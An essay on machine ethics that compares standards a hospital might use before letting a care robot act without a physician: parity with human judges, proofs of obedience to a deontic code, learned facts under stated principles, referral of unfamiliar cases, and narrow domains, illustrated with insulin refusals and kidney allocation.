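If a high average is not enough, the hospital needs another standard for deciding whether the care robot may act without a physician's approval. In September 2026, OpenAI called for safety cases, which are claims that a system is safe, supported by an argument and evidence. This suggests demand for evidence beyond average scores. The hospital could require that the robot do as well as people, that it provably follow stated principles, that it leave unfamiliar cases to someone else, or that it work only in narrow domains where experts agree.

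### Doing as well as people

Shaw, Stöckel and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Provably Moral AI Agents in Bottom-Up Learning Frameworks*, argue that nobody should hold a machine to a standard that people may fail to meet. A hospital employs a nurse even though it can't prove that she will never do wrong. They therefore ask machines only to do at least as well as people, not to be infallible. They apply this standard to machines as a population, so an individual machine may fall short as long as machines largely keep to their society's moral rules. They also exempt a machine until it has had time to learn those rules. A hospital could hardly accept that exemption without supervision, since it has a senior nurse check the insulin while trainee nurses are learning.

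Shaw and colleagues also calculate how much learning would be enough. Suppose a program chooses among |H| possible rules, one of which is right, and picks a rule that fits all its training cases. It will have an error rate of at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of training cases m satisfies

m ≥ (ln |H| − ln δ) / ε.

A model with 20 weights that can each take ten values has 10²⁰ possible rules. It needs about 4,900 cases for 95 per cent confidence that it errs at most 1 per cent of the time, and 4.9 million for an error rate of at most 1 in 100,000. Guarini's later network had 792 connections if it followed the usual design. With ten possible values for each, it would need about 183,000 cases to meet the 1 per cent target, but he trained it on 59. The formula gives a worst-case figure, so fewer cases may be enough in practice. But it also assumes that the right rule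 is among the candidates, that every verdict is right and that the training cases resemble those the model will be used on. Shaw and colleagues concede that finding a suitable model and enough cases may be harder than writing the moral rules by hand.

They therefore suggest that machines learn from one another until they agree. Each machine keeps moving its rule towards the rules of the machines it is in contact with. Suppose three care robots call the physician when the chance of harm reaches 10, 20 and 60 per cent. If they give one another equal weight, all three end up at 30 per cent. If 10 per cent was the right threshold, all three are now wrong, including the one that started out right. The team can prove that the machines will converge, but this doesn't show that the rule they agree on is right.

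Anderson and Anderson compared GenEth with ethicists in what they call an Ethical Turing Test. Alan Turing had proposed judging a machine's intelligence by comparing its conversation with a person's. In the Andersons' version, ethicists answer multiple-choice questions about dilemmas, and the machine passes if enough of its answers match theirs. Five ethicists each answered 28 questions from GenEth's four domains, and 123 of their 140 answers (88 per cent) matched GenEth's.

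The ethicists' individual rates of agreement ran from 75 per cent to 100 per cent, the highest being that of the project's own ethicist. Without that ethicist's answers, the total falls to 95 out of 112, or 85 per cent. GenEth had also trained on 17 of the 28 cases, so only the other 11 tested whether its rules extended to new cases. A majority of the ethicists agreed with GenEth on all 11. By the reasoning behind the 3/n bound, though, that result is compatible with a failure rate as high as 24 per cent, even if the 11 had been a random sample of real cases.

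The Andersons believe they could improve the result by rewording the questions to emphasize the ethical features more. This might clear up misunderstandings, but it would also steer the ethicists towards the features GenEth already uses, making the test worse at detecting anything GenEth had left out.

More recent studies ask the public to rate moral advice. Eyal Aharoni and colleagues reported in 2024 that 299 American adults rated GPT-4's moral evaluations above people's on almost every quality, including trustworthiness, without knowing which texts came from a machine. In 2025, Danica Dillion and colleagues compared GPT-4o with "The Ethicist", the *New York Times* advice column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. Americans rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct.

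These ratings are weaker evidence of moral reliability than the Andersons' smaller test of GenEth. The ethicists in that test gave their own answers, so a well-written paragraph couldn't sway them. Someone who rates finished advice may approve of a verdict she would not have reached alone. People may also apply different standards to machines and to each other. *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) describes an experiment by Bertram Malle and colleagues in which people judged a person and a robot differently when each faced the same sort of dilemma.

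The strongest objection to parity is that a verdict can seem right to every judge and still be wrong. In a 1961 survey by Donald Oken, about 90 per cent of the physicians who replied preferred not to tell cancer patients their diagnosis. When Dennis Novack and colleagues put the same questionnaire to physicians in 1979, 97 per cent preferred to tell them. A machine that hid cancer diagnoses would have passed an Ethical Turing Test judged by the 1961 physicians and failed one judged by the 1979 physicians.

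Supporters of parity can correctly reply that hospitals have no better way to assess physicians, since anyone who checks a moral verdict has to use moral judgement. The judges' fallibility is therefore not enough to disqualify the standard. But a physician's colleagues watch her work for years, ask for her reasons and hold her responsible. A machine that matches her answers, whether to 28 questions or 28,000, has only part of the record that leads people to trust her.

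### Proof that the machine obeys a code

Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006), in *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*, reject test results as a basis for trusting a robot, because it can succeed in every trial and then fail in the next case. They propose that a robot perform only actions it can prove permissible under an ethical code that people have chosen. Designers want this so that they can predict what the robot will and won't do, and afterwards follow its reasoning in a proof that a program can translate into English.

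People first write a code for the hospital and translate it into deontic logic, which has symbols for what an agent ought to do. They add general truths, such as how earlier and later moments are related, and local facts, such as the floor plan. Before each important action, a program searches for a proof that the action is permissible.

Bringsjord and colleagues illustrate the method with two robots in an intensive care unit. The first looks after a patient on life support, whose organs could save five other people. The second looks after a patient in extreme pain who needs a very costly drug. The designers want neither robot to harm its patient, and they use the program to check whether each of four codes guarantees that outcome.

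| Code | Life support | Pain drug | Does it guarantee the best outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| J | The first robot ought to end it | No rule | No |
| J* | The first robot ought to end it | The second robot ought to delay it | No |
| O | No rule | The second robot ought not to delay it | No |
| O* | The first robot ought not to end it | The second robot ought not to delay it | Yes |

Code O fails because it has no rule about life support, even though nothing in it is objectionable. A reader might overlook such a gap in a long code, but a prover would find it. The prover could find this one only because the designers had already listed ending life support as a possible action and ranked the outcomes. The proof would not cover an action nobody had thought of, such as stirring a drug into a patient's juice.

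A rule learned from cases can pass part of this test if people can read it. A program could run GenEth's driving rule on all 18,225 rows and look for pairs of options where the rule ranks each above the other, as it does for the driver who swerves to miss a child. Neural networks are harder to check. Shaw and colleagues suggest extracting logical sentences from parts of a network and flagging any that conflict, but in 2018 they had not yet built a working version. Either check could show that a rule is consistent, but a consistent rule can still be bad.

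The logic itself can also break down when somebody has already done wrong. Bringsjord and colleagues take an example from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm:

1. Jones ought to perform life-saving surgery.
2. It ought to be that if he performs it, he tells the patient that he is going to.
3. If he doesn't perform it, he ought not to tell her that he is going to.
4. He doesn't perform it.

This situation is possible, but in standard deontic logic the first two statements imply that Jones ought to tell the patient and the last two imply that he ought not to, which the logic treats as a contradiction. Since a contradiction implies every statement in classical logic, a robot that reasoned this way could prove any action permissible. Hospital robots would face such situations whenever a human colleague neglected a duty. Bringsjord and colleagues acknowledge the problem and point to other deontic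 logics that can handle it, and they were trying to adapt these logics for machines.

Proofs also depend on the facts that go into them. A robot that wrongly believes a cup holds only juice can construct a valid proof that it may hand the cup to a patient who has refused the drug inside. Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021), in *Automated argument adjudication to solve ethical problems in multi-agent environments*, address the related problem of how a machine can solve an ethical problem using reports from other machines that may contradict one another. The rest of the robot's software matters too. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, in *Ethical Regulation of Robots Must Be Embedded in Their Operating Systems*, warn that ethical control added above the operating system would be "at best dangerously brittle".

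Brundage's argument that machine ethics can't guarantee ethical conduct applies to this method too. People may choose a bad code or fail to agree on one, and some of the robot's information will be false. The search for a proof may also take too long, although Bringsjord and colleagues expect modern provers to handle the roughly four million statements a robot might need. Brundage adds that even a complete technical solution would not ensure good results for society. For instance, a hospital could install a perfectly obedient robot and then dismiss the nurses who used to notice things the robot can't.

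A defender of proof can accept all this and still argue that a proof establishes more than any test score does. It shows that the action is permissible if the code is right and the facts are true, which gives the hospital two definite things to check.

### Learning the facts and stating the principles

Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, argue that facts about how people judge can't by themselves establish how anyone ought to act. Asking ethicists instead of the public doesn't solve this, because ethicists' judgements can be biased too, and designers need independent principles to decide which training data to trust. The paper concludes that people should state the principles in logic and the machine should learn only facts.

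Kim and colleagues combine ethical principles with machine learning through what they call a test proposition. The machine starts with an action plan of the form "if the facts are such-and-such, do A". The test proposition is a factual claim that, according to the principles, must be true if the plan is to be ethical. Machine learning helps to judge whether it is true.

Suppose the care robot considers this plan: if a patient refuses her tablet but would take a vitamin, tell her the tablet is a vitamin. The generalization principle, which comes from the tradition of Immanuel Kant, requires, roughly, that the plan would still work if everyone with the same reasons followed it. The test proposition is then that patients would still believe carers if all carers lied about tablets. Data on patients' trust could help test this claim, which is almost certainly false. The robot therefore rejects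 the plan without needing any stored verdict about lying.

Hooker and Kim's *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics* (2018) derives ethical principles from the conditions an agent's reasons must meet to be coherent. They present this as an improvement on the Andersons' approach because it never has to reconcile conflicting intuitions. However, philosophers have disputed such derivations since Kant's, so a hospital that relied on one would still face disagreement, now about the principles rather than the cases.

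Keeping the learned part purely factual is also hard. A principle of respect for autonomy applies to a refusal only if the patient understands what she is refusing, and deciding how much understanding is enough takes moral judgement. If a learned program makes that decision and gets it wrong in 1 per cent of refusals, the robot can act wrongly in up to 1 per cent of them even though every proof remains valid. The hybrid still has an advantage over learning verdicts directly, because a nurse can talk to the patient and discover that the program misjudged her understanding.

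### Passing on unfamiliar cases

Bringsjord and colleagues' robots suspend an action and consult people when they can't reach a verdict under their code. A robot that learns from cases could similarly judge only refusals close to settled ones and refer the rest to people. Suppose the hospital tests it on 1,000 refusals and groups them by distance from the nearest settled case.

| Distance from the nearest settled case | Refusals | Errors |
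|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 3 |
| 1 | 250 | 5 |
| 2 | 100 | 12 |
| 3 or more | 50 | 20 |

If the robot answers everything, it makes 40 errors in 1,000, or 4 per cent. If it refers the 50 strangest refusals to the physician, it makes 20 errors in the remaining 950, or 2.1 per cent. If it answers only at distances 0 and 1, it makes 8 errors in 850, or 0.9 per cent. Answering only exact matches reduces the rate to 0.5 per cent, but the physician then gets 400 calls.

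The hospital should also count the physician's errors. A robot limited to distances 0 and 1 passes 150 refusals to her. If she misjudges one in ten, she adds 15 errors to the robot's 8, and the total of 23 is still well below 40. The hospital also has to require the robot to answer a minimum share of cases, because a robot that passed every case to the physician would make no errors but would be useless.

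All this depends on the robot's ability to tell which refusals are unfamiliar, which it judges by a distance calculated from the features on record. Suppose that 20 of the 50 strangest refusals are strange in a way that no feature records, as when the physician on duty is the patient's estranged husband, and so look like exact matches. If the robot gets 40 per cent of them wrong, as it did with the strangest group as a whole, it makes 8 errors on them. A robot that answers only exact matches then makes 11 errors in 620, or 1.8 per cent, more than three times the rate the hospital expected. The hospital can't detect this from the overall score, which is still 40 errors in 1,000.

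To check for this, testers could include refusals they know are unfamiliar to the robot among the test cases and count how many it passes on to a person. They can only include the kinds of unfamiliar refusal they have thought of. A language model's confidence might help identify others, but the older models tested on ETHICS were poor at recognising contested cases, so a hospital would need to measure this ability in whatever model it planned to use.

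Referring a case to a person can also do harm. If a patient refuses insulin at three in the morning while the physician is in surgery, waiting for an answer is itself a decision. The hospital has to choose what the robot does in the meantime, and this default needs as much moral thought as any verdict. The people on call also receive mostly hard cases, and they may be out of practice if the robot has handled the easy ones for months.

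### Keeping to narrow domains

The Andersons would limit the robot's whole domain instead of leaving it to sort cases one by one. For example, a hospital would decide before using the robot that it may remind patients about medicines and do nothing else of moral importance. The hospital would then check that experts agree about the cases that can arise in that role. A domain as small as MedEthEx's could meet this standard completely, because the robot could look up the experts' verdict on each of the 18 cases.

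The hospital also has to decide how much agreement is enough. In the Ethical Turing Test, all five ethicists agreed with GenEth on 17 of the 28 questions. The Andersons also count majority agreement on the other 11 as a consensus. The hospital may want more than a majority of five before it lets a machine act alone when the stakes are high, but requiring unanimity would exclude 39 per cent of those questions. Where ethicists disagree, GenEth can help show whether they see different features, see the same features to different degrees, or give them different weights. Some disagreements might disappear once the ethicists see this.

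Restricted domains are also where Graff thinks moral machines may be feasible. But a robot with a restricted task can still meet situations outside its domain. Suppose a robot offers a patient a vitamin pill, and she refuses it and mentions that she doesn't expect to need vitamins much longer. The robot is still doing its permitted task, but the conversation may now be about suicide, which no expert approved it to handle. It has to notice the change and call somebody, so restriction requires the same ability to recognise unfamiliar situations that abstention does.

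The cancer surveys also count against this standard. Physicians in 1961 agreed with one another about hiding diagnoses more strongly than the ethicists agreed with GenEth, so a hospital looking for a domain with expert consensus might well have chosen that one. Also asking patients would have helped, since physicians were hiding the diagnoses from them.

### Choosing who gets a kidney

Suppose a transplant centre considers letting a program decide which of two patients receives a kidney. A wrong choice may lead to a patient's death, nobody can reverse it, and the kidney won't keep for more than a day or two.

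To show parity, the program would have to match the choices of the centre's committee. If committee members waver as much as people did over one contested comparison in the larger kidney experiment, even a program that always predicted a member's usual choice would match her actual choices only 86 per cent of the time. The program therefore couldn't score high in the cases where the centre wants help, and a high score wouldn't show that the choices were fair.

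The centre could write a rule that a patient's race and wealth must never affect the ranking, and prove that the program doesn't use either of them directly. But the committee couldn't use a proof to decide whether five more years of life for one patient outweigh two more years of waiting for the other. It would have to decide that itself and put its answer into the code before the centre could prove that the program follows it.

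A natural rule would be for the program to decide only when one patient has at least as strong a claim on every feature and a stronger one on at least one. Otherwise it would abstain and leave the case to the committee. The first kidney experiment used four features with three values each. If people agree on which values strengthen a claim, one patient meets this test in 2,430 of the 6,561 possible pairings, or 37 per cent. The committee would have to decide the other 63 per cent, in each case before the kidney spoiled.

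Under the narrowest restriction, the program would check blood groups and look for missing records, and people would make every choice between patients. Experts agree about those checks, and the program could do them reliably, but it would no longer be making moral judgements.

The centre could combine these by using a proof for the exclusions, the program's verdict where one patient is clearly ahead, and the committee for the rest. It would then have good grounds to trust the program with the 37 per cent of pairings that the committee would have found easiest.
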